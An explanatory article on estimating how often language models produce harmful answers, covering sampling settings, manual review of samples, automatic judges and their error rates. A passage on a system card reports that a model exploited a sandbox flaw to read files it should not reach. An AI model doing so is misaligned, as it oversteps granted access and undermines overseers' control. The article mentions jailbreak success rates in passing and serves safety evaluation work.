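# Evaluating language-model safety across the full range of possible outputs

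## How one prompt leads to many possible answers

A safety evaluation tries to establish whether, and how often, a language model produces harmful text. An evaluator sends the model a prompt, such as a request for an email that tricks people into giving up their banking details, and records whether the model refuses or complies. But the same prompt can produce many different answers. The wording usually changes between attempts, and a model that has refused nine thousand times may comply on the next one. The evaluator therefore has to judge the whole range of possible answers, most of which nobody will ever see.

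The *target model* is the model whose safety is being evaluated. A *continuation* is any text that the model could produce after a given prompt. The *output distribution* is the full set of continuations, each with its probability.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model works in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and any text generated so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The loop stops when the procedure picks a special token that marks the end. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) gives this loop as the basic way of sampling from a model. *Plain sampling* means running this loop repeatedly from the same prompt, under the model's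 ordinary settings, to collect independent answers.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *InFerActive* that the same model given the same prompt always produces the same probabilities, and only the random draw from them varies. The output distribution is therefore fixed and measurable, much as a loaded die has the same odds on every throw.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 as the first token, then gives a comma 0.9 after "Sorry", then gives "but" 0.5 after "Sorry,". The chance that the answer opens with "Sorry, but" is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.315. In general, for a prompt x and an answer y made of n tokens,

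P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Since the factors are almost always below one, any particular long text has a tiny probability. Even if every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about seven in ten billion.

The last calculation inside the model, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero, however small. A model sampled without any restriction could therefore, in principle, produce any text that its vocabulary can spell, including harmful text. Since a harmful answer is always possible from such a model, an evaluator needs to know the total probability of all harmful answers.

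### Sampling settings

*Sampling settings* control how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. The same model can behave quite differently under different settings. In the simplified example below, someone asks for the fraudulent email, and the answer can start with only four tokens. "Sorry" leads to a refusal, "I" usually does, and "Sure" and "First" mostly lead to compliance. The figures are rounded.

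| First token | Model's own probabilities (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.70 | 0.913 | 0.490 | 0.778 | 0.714 | 1 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.262 | 0.222 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.166 | 0 | 0.082 | 0 |
| First | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Temperature* is a number t that divides the model's raw scores before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling so that they sum to one. At t = 0.5, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02 are squared to give 0.49, 0.04, 0.0064 and 0.0004, and each is then divided by their sum, 0.5368. Lower temperatures shift probability towards tokens that were already likely, and higher ones shift it towards rare tokens. *Top-k* keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities.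 *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, "Sorry" and "I" total only 0.90, so top-p also keeps "Sure" but drops "First". *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, so it gives one fixed answer.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p to improve generated prose. Text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became incoherent because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, each with negligible probability, together came up too often. Searching for the most probable text produced loops of the same phrase. Sampling from a fixed number k of the most likely tokens did not solve the problem, because hundreds of next words are reasonable in some places and only one or two in others. Top-p lets the number of candidates change from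 one position to the next.

For a safety evaluator, however, cutting off the tail can hide failures. With k = 2 in the toy case, no answer can open with "Sure", so a test under that setting would miss every failure that starts this way. The evaluator could not use the results to judge a product that runs the same model at temperature 1.

Users of the leading commercial models mostly can no longer choose the sampling settings. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 5 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out all three. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and any request for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Outsiders testing Astra therefore get text generated with OpenAI's settings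 and no token probabilities. The calculations in this section are still possible for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### The token tree

The output distribution is easiest to picture as a tree with the prompt at its root. Each possible first token has a branch from the root, marked with that token's probability. Each of those branches splits into branches for the possible second tokens, and so on until an end token closes the path. Each complete path is one continuation, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. The probabilities on the branches leaving any one point add up to one, so all the answers opening with "Sure" have a combined probability equal to that of the "Sure" branch, which is exactly 0.08 at temperature 1. The combined probability of a set of continuations is the set's *probability mass*, and the tree gives the mass of all the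 continuations that share an opening without listing them.

Listing every possible answer is infeasible. With only ten options for each token, there are 100 possible sequences after two tokens, 10,000 after four and 10²⁰ after twenty, which is about the length of a sentence. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) gives the full count as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length, or roughly 10⁹⁴ for a vocabulary of 50,000 and an answer of twenty tokens.

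Most of those paths have next to no probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how concentrated the probability is. Their *branching factor* is the number of equally likely options per step that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual, unequal probabilities. (Formally, it is the exponential of the output distribution's entropy per token.) They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, alignment reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop could be far larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. If those figures held for twenty tokens, the base model would have about 4 × 10²¹ effective paths and the aligned model 38. In practice, the branching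 factor usually falls further as the answer goes on.

A low branching factor does not show that a model is safe. The branching factor is an average weighted by probability, so a branch that the model enters once in ten thousand answers barely changes it. Yang and colleagues also took their main measurements with top-p at 0.9, which removes many of the unlikely tokens before the calculation. Their result therefore describes the model's usual behaviour rather than its rare failures.

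Even when a task narrows the range of likely answers, a modest number of samples may not cover them. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports a test of this on translation models, whose task constrains the answer more than most chat prompts do. The experimenters drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On average, these covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. Coverage ranged from nearly all of the probability for some sentences to almost none for others, where no single translation stood out as more likely than the rest. These models are small by today's standards, and the exact percentages will not carry over to current ones, but the experiment shows that a thousand samples can miss much of the probability.

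Some models generate reasoning tokens before the visible reply, and these tokens are part of the same tree of possible outputs. Many different chains of reasoning can end in the same reply, so the reply's probability is the total probability of all the paths that lead to it. Claude Opus 5 returns the reasoning text empty by default, so an evaluator may see only the reply at the end of each path.

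### Many wordings, one kind of answer

A model can be reliable even if nearly every text it could produce is improbable, because people care about what kind of answer they get, and each kind includes a great many texts. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) defines the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that share it. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The model looks undecided if each wording is counted separately, but the probability that it answers Paris in some form is 0.9.

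The same splitting can make a common idea look rare. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observe that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where either would do, so each is less probable than the idea they share. The effect is much larger for longer answers. A model might refuse a request 99 times in 100 even if no single refusal has a probability above one in a billion. Likewise, if an evaluator finds a harmful answer and calculates that the model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing it, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about how often the model writes something equally bad in other words.

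*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two ways to estimate how likely a model is to give each kind of answer. Both start by sorting a batch of answers into groups by meaning. One then adds up the computed probabilities of the texts in each group, and the other counts the answers in each group. Counting doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it is the only one of the two methods an outsider can use on a model like GPT-6 Astra.

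### The failure rate

Safety evaluation usually needs just two kinds of answer, acceptable and not. A *judge* does the sorting. It may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and it labels each answer as a failure or as no failure. The *failure rate* of a prompt is the probability mass of everything on the failing side:

failure rate(x) = the sum of P(y | x) over every continuation y that the judge labels a failure

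Kapoor and colleagues write it as a sum of this sort, restricted to continuations up to a chosen length. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it as the probability that the judge marks a single sampled answer harmful. Without the length limit, the two definitions give the same quantity.

In the toy case, suppose the judge would fail none of the answers that open with "Sorry", 5% of those that open with "I", 75% of those that open with "Sure" and all of those that open with "First". At temperature 1, the failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 1, or 9%. Changing only how the first token is picked gives a rate of 22% at temperature 2, 7.1% with top-p at 0.95, 1.3% at temperature 0.5 and 1.1% with top-k at 2. A failure rate therefore needs to be reported with its sampling settings to be usable. Real settings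 apply at every step, not just the first, so real differences could be larger or smaller than these.

Greedy decoding gives a refusal here and would suggest a rate of zero. The greedy answer may not even represent most sampled answers. If "Sorry" had a probability of 0.4 and "Sure" and "First" had 0.3 each, greedy decoding would still open with "Sorry", while most sampled answers would begin as if complying.

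### Which prompt arrives, and which answer comes back

A failure in real use requires both that someone sends a certain prompt and that the model happens to generate a bad answer to it. Angell and colleagues treat these as the two axes of safety evaluation. *Input risk* concerns which prompts users send, from ordinary questions to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. *Output risk* concerns which answer the model gives to a particular prompt. Each prompt has its own tree of possible answers and its own failure rate, and the risk in use is the average of those rates, weighted by how often users send each prompt.

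According to Angell and colleagues, most existing work explores the first axis, varying the prompt. Researchers collect varied prompts or search for adversarial ones, then draw one or a few answers for each. Output risk gets less attention, though it becomes more important as use grows. If people send a prompt a million times a day, even a failure rate of one in a million leads to about one failure a day on average. Finding such a failure by plain sampling takes a very large number of answers. Most of the methods in the following sections were developed for that reason, and they take the prompt as given and study the answers.

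An evaluator who draws only one answer per prompt can't tell whether a few prompts always fail or many prompts fail occasionally. Suppose a thousand prompts, each sampled once, produce ten failures. Ten of the prompts might fail every time while the other 990 never do, or all thousand might fail one time in a hundred. In the first case, the evaluator has a list of ten prompts to fix. In the second, chance determined which prompts made the list, and repeating the test would produce a different one.

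## Reviewing random samples in a spreadsheet

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to sample some answers, read them and count the failures. The evaluator chooses the prompts, which may come from a published collection or from records of real use, and fixes the sampling settings. They draw the same number of answers to each prompt by plain sampling and paste them into a spreadsheet, one per row, with columns for the prompt, the settings, the full text of the answer and a label. A judge labels each answer, and the evaluator reports the percentage of failures.

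With 200 prompts and five answers to each, the sheet has 1,000 rows. The five rows for the request for a fraudulent email might look like this:

| Row | Prompt | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 17 | Sorry, but I can't help with an email meant to trick people. | No failure |
| 82 | 17 | Sorry, but I can't help write an email meant to trick people. | No failure |
| 83 | 17 | I won't write that, but I can explain how to spot such emails. | No failure |
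| 84 | 17 | Sure. Here is a draft that appears to come from a bank … | Failure |
| 85 | 17 | Sorry, but I can't help with that. | No failure |

An evaluator can calculate two percentages from the same sheet. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 answers are failures, and all 12 come from four of the 200 prompts. Then 1.2% of the answers are failures, but 2% of the prompts produced at least one. The share of answers estimates the average failure rate across the prompts. The share of prompts tends to rise as the evaluator draws more answers to each, because every extra answer is another chance for a prompt to fail. This second percentage means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of answers per prompt.

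### How people review answers in practice

For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models, including doctors, start-up founders and two artist-researchers who examine chatbots' attitudes to queer identities. All eight read answers by hand and said that automatic evaluations were no use for developing their applications. They typically read tens to hundreds of answers, either in a chat window, which was slow, or in a spreadsheet. Spreadsheets were clumsy to fill, but many used them because they made the answers easier to read and share.

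One founder had a few people sit in a conference room and read through all of a large set of answers. He stressed catching problematic outliers, since preventing them was key to keeping users' trust. Another founder printed a thousand answers, marked which ones worked for the company's purpose, and used those marks to choose a model.

Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers, ten of them doctoral students, before designing GROVE, a tool that merges many answers into one graph. The researchers often drew five to ten answers to see how a model behaved. They mostly read them in programming notebooks or plain text files, which present much the same list as a spreadsheet. They found long blocks of answers overwhelming and had trouble seeing how the answers were alike and how they differed. They considered rare outliers disproportionately important for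 reliability and safety, but a sample of five to ten answers will seldom include one. Before she could query the model from a program, one participant had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times to bring out its unusual behaviour.

The interviews with these 21 people are good evidence that reading long lists is hard work. They are weaker evidence of how a safety team at a large developer operates, because few of the 21 were testing for harmful answers.

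### What random rows can establish

Plain sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. If a prompt's failure rate is p and the evaluator draws n answers independently, the expected number of failures is n × p, so the expected share of failures is p. A single batch may give an estimate that is too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero over many batches. This is true of any model, including those whose token probabilities the evaluator can't see. Any mistakes the judge makes will still carry over into the estimate.

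The evaluator also has to count every answer drawn, including duplicates. Suppose a batch of 100 answers contains the same refusal 90 times, eight other distinct refusals and two different failures. Deleting the duplicates to save reading time would leave 11 rows and raise the share of failures from 2% to 18%. Stopping at the first failure also inflates the result on average. If the true failure rate is 1%, an evaluator who always stops there and divides one by the number of answers drawn will report an average of 4.7%.

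A spreadsheet also keeps the raw text, which matters because reviewers often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and a summary may leave it out. Gero and colleagues found that automated analysis rarely captured what their interviewees wanted to see. When Reif and colleagues tested GROVE, people answered detailed questions more accurately from a plain list than from the graph.

Finally, other people can check the work. Anyone who doubts the final percentage can read the rows used to calculate it. A second reviewer can label the same rows without seeing the first reviewer's labels, and the team can then discuss the rows where the labels differ. If the team later changes its definition of a failure, it can relabel the old answers instead of sampling new ones.

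### What the rows leave out

The five example rows could have come from the toy model of the previous section, which opens with "Sorry" 70% of the time, "I" 20%, "Sure" 8% and "First" 2%. The sheet doesn't show those probabilities, so someone who saw only these rows might guess that the model complies one time in five, when its failure rate is 9%. With an open-weight model, the evaluator could add a column for the probability of each answer's opening, which would be more useful than the tiny probability of its full text.

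The sheet also omits any option that the model didn't take in the sampled answers. No answer in the example opens with "First", although every answer with that opening would be a failure. Even a batch of 50 answers would miss this opening about 36% of the time. The model's first-token probabilities would show it without any sampling.

The sheet also doesn't mark where two answers diverge. Rows 81 and 82 are identical for five words, and then the next word is "with" in one and "write" in the other. That split makes no difference to safety. But if a refusal and a compliant answer share a long opening, the evaluator can use the word where they diverge to decide where to look for more failures. To find that word in a spreadsheet, a reader has to compare the two texts, which may be hundreds of rows apart.

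Most of what a reviewer reads is repetitive, since about 70 of every 100 answers from the toy model are refusals that open with "Sorry". The answers that open with "I" need close attention, because 5% of them start like refusals and then turn into failures. These failures are one in every hundred answers overall, so a tired reviewer who has begun to skim could easily miss them.

A static sheet also doesn't let evaluators follow up on what they find. After reading row 84, an evaluator might want to know how harmful the answers that open with "Sure" can get. Collecting 50 of them by plain sampling would take about 625 draws. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can instead fix "Sure" as the first token and sample 50 continuations. Including those answers in the sheet's percentage would bias it, because the evaluator chose how they begin.

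### Improving the display

Gero and colleagues tried to make long lists easier to read while still showing every answer in full. They built five views:

| View | What appears on screen | How people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | Answers side by side, arranged by model, prompt or repeated draw | To compare answers with less scrolling |
| Exact matches | Long stretches of text that several answers share, each in its own colour | To judge how uniform the answers were |
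| Unique words | The five most distinctive words in each answer, highlighted | To get the gist of an answer quickly |
| Clustering in the grid | Similar sentences from similar places in different answers, in one colour | To skip familiar sentences and notice unusual ones |
| Interleaved clustering | The same groups of sentences listed together, with repeated words greyed out | To compare versions of a sentence and find one-off ideas |

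Both clustering views use an algorithm that starts with each sentence in its own group. It goes through every pair of sentences, starting with those that share the most words. It merges the two sentences' groups if the sentences are similar enough in wording and in position within the answer, and if at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group come from different answers. A sentence that matches no others stays in its own group and may be worth a closer look.

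The researchers compared these views with an ordinary list in a study of 24 graduate students. In one task, each student chose and edited one of nine email drafts. The new views made no significant difference to how satisfied the students were with the result or how long they took. In the other task, they had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, both older OpenAI models. They found significantly more differences with the new views, but they also spent longer on the task, 9.7 minutes on average against 8.8. Since people who spent more time found more differences, part of the benefit may have come from holding the students' attention. The clustered grid was the most popular view.

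Eight case studies, in which people brought their own tasks, are closer to a search for failures. One participant, who was writing prompts for a journalism tool, had been wary of looking at many answers at once. When she did, she saw that her prompt had failed in one answer out of 50, which was enough to break the web application she had planned. If she had read only ten of those answers, chosen at random, she would have had a 20% chance of seeing the failure. Another participant, studying how models write about history, used a small model that repeated whole sentences across its answers. Once the repeated sentences were coloured in, the participant could find the unusual answers by looking for plain text. Refusals are often just as repetitive, so the same method could work well in a safety review. But it needs some repetition, and stories and poems varied so much that the clustering found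 nothing to highlight.

Highlighting could cause safety reviewers to miss a harmful answer. One student said she didn't finish reading a sentence if it had the same colour as one she had already read. "I can help you write that email" and "I can't help you write that email" differ by a single word, so an algorithm that compares wording would probably give them the same colour. Gero and colleagues did not measure how often people overlooked a rare harmful answer. They acknowledge that they tested few tasks of that kind and that some might require hundreds or thousands of answers.

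### Reported numbers of answers per prompt

Anyone reading a published percentage faces a more basic problem if the developer doesn't state how many answers it drew to each prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document published with the models in September, is a recent example of mixed practice. (Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both, with a new card that is the subject of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

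The card's main test of harmful requests uses single messages in seven languages, covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. The score is the share of prompts where the model's response did not facilitate the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, with a margin of 0.73 points, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message), and 99.53% in the consumer app, which has one. Anthropic does not state the number of answers per prompt alongside these results, and refers to the earlier card for Claude Opus 5 for most of the method. From the percentage alone, a reader can't tell whether a failing prompt failed on its only attempt or on one of many. The card shows that failures cluster by topic. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differed by almost two points, and illegal substances accounted for most of that gap.

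In a new test on covert influence campaigns, Anthropic ran 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, so one bad conversation among the 160 changes the overall result by about 0.6 percentage points. Another Claude model plays the user and writes new messages for each conversation, so both the input and the output vary within a scenario. If two of the ten conversations go wrong, the reason may be what the simulated user wrote or chance in the target model's replies.

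The broadest test in the card covers many situations a few times each. An investigator model probed the target in roughly 2,100 scenarios over about 4,100 sessions, or about two sessions per scenario, though one session can contain dozens of conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of sessions could characterise them well, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing. In outside testing, for example, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in the sandbox (the isolated computer environment set up for the test) and read files it should not have been able to reach, but this happened in only one of thousands of trials, so ten trials would almost certainly have missed it.

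### Automatic judges and searchable transcripts

Nobody can read thousands of trials carefully. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 answers would take one person 83 hours. If an automatic judge scores them all and the person reads only the 100 most worrying, that takes 50 minutes. All 10,000 answers remain on file, so other reviewers can search them later to answer different questions. After the sandbox incident, for example, the testers searched their records and found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test.

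Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates both testing and judging. A researcher uses ordinary language to describe a situation to explore. A language model called the *auditor* then plans a conversation with the target model, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the target tries to use. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise). Researchers can sort and filter the transcripts by these scores and read the most concerning ones. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions and found it most valuable when people combined the scores with careful reading of the transcripts.

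Petri's auditor adapts to what the target does, and it can roll a conversation back and try something else. This helps it find bad behaviour, but it also means the transcripts are not a random sample of the target's answers to fixed prompts, so the share with high scores is not a failure rate. Anthropic advises using the scores from its own similar audit in the system card mainly to compare models.

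An evaluator who wants a failure rate can use just the judging and the search on answers drawn by plain sampling. Scoring and sorting the rows doesn't change which answers are in the batch, so the sample remains random. Every row still counts towards the total, even if nobody reads it. The evaluator should also read a random selection of the rows that the judge passed, to find out what it misses. Because the evaluator doesn't have to read every row, the batch can be much larger, but the judge can only flag failures that appear in it.

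## Defining a failure and fixing the test settings

An automatic judge makes it affordable to score 100,000 answers to one prompt, but the measured failure rate still depends on choices the evaluator makes before sampling: what counts as a failure, which judge applies that definition, how the model picks its tokens, how long an answer may run, and what system prompt the model receives. The evaluator's access to the model limits some of these choices. An evaluator who leaves any of the choices open until the answers are in can unintentionally shift the result, for example by deciding that a few awkward answers were not failures.

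### The event to count

For the fraudulent email, a failure could be any answer that doesn't refuse, any answer that contains a usable part of the email, or only a complete message that a fraudster could send. The same batch of answers gives a different failure rate under each definition. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and had other language models label the answers. Of Llama's answers, 83.1% were refusals, 10.9% complied in part and 5.9% complied in full. Its failure rate is 5.9% if only full compliance counts as a failure, and 16.8% if partial compliance counts too.

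The definition should also specify whether harmful content has to work to count as a failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) let labellers mark an answer as harmful if it went along with the request, even if its instructions would fail in practice. That suits a test of whether safety training holds, but a test of how much help a criminal would get needs a stricter definition and probably a judge with expert knowledge.

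Compliance is a failure only if the request was harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found that they included questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models for prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

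### Length, system prompt and other settings

A model can begin to comply and then refuse, or refuse and then comply. A test that cuts answers off after 50 tokens would misjudge both kinds of answer. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) favour judging the full answer, up to the model's own end token, because that is what a user would see. An evaluator who needs a limit to save money should report the limit and the share of answers that reached it.

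The system prompt can matter even more. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B, changing only details of the setup. With the chat template that Meta recommends (the markup that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the reply), the attack succeeded at least once for 77% of prompts. Without a system message, it succeeded for 47%. The rate was 71% on a compressed copy of the model and 85% with the default template in a popular software library. Removing the system message made this model look safer, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored better with its consumer app's system prompt than with none. Since it is hard to guess whether a system prompt will raise or lower the score, the evaluator should use the one that the real product uses.

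*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to document and justify their sampling settings, and to record which company served the model and whether its safeguards were on. It also warns them to tune the setup on different prompts from those used for the final result. The guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, is mostly about capability tests and leaves out refusal testing, but this advice applies just as well here.

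The settings a tester reports may not be the ones the model used. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, notes in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that requests to that model may still include temperature, top-p or top-k, but that the values have no effect. A tester who requested temperature zero would therefore be wrong to report that the test ran at that setting.

### What each level of access allows

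*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. The table adapts this scheme to measuring failure rates.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Finished answers, sometimes with the reasoning before them | Counting failures among sampled answers |
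| Token probabilities (a form of grey-box access) | The probability of each token in an answer, and often of the likeliest alternatives | Calculating how probable an answer or its opening was, and seeing likely branches that the sample missed |
| Model weights (white-box) | The model itself | Choosing every sampling setting, continuing from any branch, sampling from an altered model and correcting for the change, and rerunning the same version later |

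Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can also help a rival work out the model's size and design, which gives developers a reason to withhold them. Even in text-only testing, a limit on the number of requests may keep the sample too small to learn much from. Evaluators should therefore estimate how many answers they need before negotiating for access.

### Why rare failures need a better judge

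A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real failure, or it can flag a safe answer. Its *catch rate* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-flag rate* is the share of safe answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use the standard formula for what the evaluator will see on average:

share of answers flagged = catch rate × failure rate + false-flag rate × (1 − failure rate)

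Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers, and the judge flags 90% of failures and one in 1,000 safe answers. In a batch of 100,000 answers, the judge will flag about nine of the ten expected failures and about 100 safe answers. Only nine of the 109 flags, or about 8%, are real failures. An evaluator who counted every flag as a failure would report about 11 times the true failure rate.

The same judge would do well on a model that failed often:

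| True failure rate | Real flags per 100,000 answers | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 90 | 99% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 99 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% | 0.19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.10% |

The last column levels off at about 0.1%, the judge's own false-flag rate. When the true failure rate is below that level, making the model ten times safer would barely change the measured rate. Drawing more answers doesn't help, since a million would give about 90 real flags and 1,000 false ones.

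Overall accuracy does not show this problem. If one answer in 10,000 is a failure, this judge labels 99.9% of answers correctly, but a judge that passed every answer without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time. An evaluator choosing a judge needs to know separately how often it flags acceptable answers and how often it misses failures.

### How often judges are wrong

Real judges are often much worse than the one in the example. MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses automatic judges to check their output for problems ranging from unsafe advice to answers that end abruptly. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that these judges recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model re-examined all the recorded failures and did not confirm 94% of them. On a benchmark of 2,482 invented cases, only 24 of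 the judges' 4,002 flags, or 0.6%, were real.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on answers to harmful requests, many of them altered by automated attacks. One judge flagged 6,642 answers as harmful. People then labelled each of these answers and agreed with the judge on 1,437, or 22%. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a selection of these answers, half harmful and half harmless. This test was unusually hard because the first judge had already flagged every answer in it. Nobody labelled the answers that the first judge passed, so the study can't show how many failures that judge missed.

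Judges differ in whether they make more false flags or more misses. In a human check of 500 answers from models that process audio, *SARSteer* (2025) reports 43 false flags and three misses. All 43 wrongly flagged answers opened with a clear refusal and went on to harmless material on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous. By contrast, several judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one of them, misses outnumbered false flags by as much as 20 to one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for a commercial transaction agent that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. With such a judge, one can infer almost nothing about the true rate from a flag rate near zero.

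A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject matter. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. An evaluator therefore can't take a judge's error rates from a published test on another topic.

### Catching the judge's mistakes

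The most reliable way to remove false flags is to have people read every flagged answer. In the worked example, that means reading 109 answers, which takes about 55 minutes at 30 seconds each. If the readers make no mistakes, they will confirm nine failures in 100,000, close to the true figure of ten. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the false flags, they will count five false failures along with the nine real ones, so it is worth having a second person read every answer the first confirms.

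A second automatic judge is cheaper, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent. Of the 109 flags, it would confirm about eight real failures and 0.1 false ones, so nearly all the confirmed flags would be real. If it repeated half of the first judge's false flags, 50 of them would remain and only 14% of the confirmed flags would be real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that shared mistakes are common. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and for some types of request the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

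MagicSchool ran the same judge up to five times on an answer and raised a flag only if every run failed it. The team also chose a suitable judge model for each kind of problem and rewrote many of the instructions so that borderline cases would pass. The benchmark then produced 88 flags, of which 43 were real. Some of that improvement came from narrowing the definition of a failure, which was reasonable for a team deciding what to fix. In a safety evaluation, the same change would lower the reported failure rate without making the model safer.

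None of these steps finds failures that the judge missed, and a random check of the unflagged answers will seldom find one when they are rare. In the worked example, one failure remains among 99,891 unflagged answers, so reading 1,000 of them would give about a 1% chance of finding it. The check is more useful for exposing a very poor judge. If the true failure rate were 1% and the judge caught only a fifth of the failures, a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would include about eight missed failures.

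Evaluators can also give the judge known failures to see whether it flags them. MagicSchool's judges caught all 570 severe failures that the team invented for this test. But some of the 21 judges saw only 12 cases each, too few to rule out a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team also deliberately made every case blatant, and subtle failures would be harder to catch.

It is tempting to correct the percentage with arithmetic instead. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual correction, which rearranges the earlier formula:

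estimated failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. But if the evaluator had put the false-flag rate at 0.0009, the estimate would double, and at 0.0011 it would fall below zero. Measuring the false-flag rate to within about 10% would require labelling roughly 100,000 safe answers by hand, as many as the whole batch.

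Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, allow for this uncertainty when testing whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels and a limit of 25%. A sample of 100 would probably contain no false flags from the judge in the example, so when failures are rare, people's time is better spent reading the flagged outputs.

The judge should also stay the same throughout. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become less accurate.

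### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges score about 5.3 million answers. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Researchers also draw different prompts from the same collections, sometimes only 40 or 50 prompts, and often don't report how they chose them. A gap between two published scores may therefore come from the prompts or the judge rather than the models.

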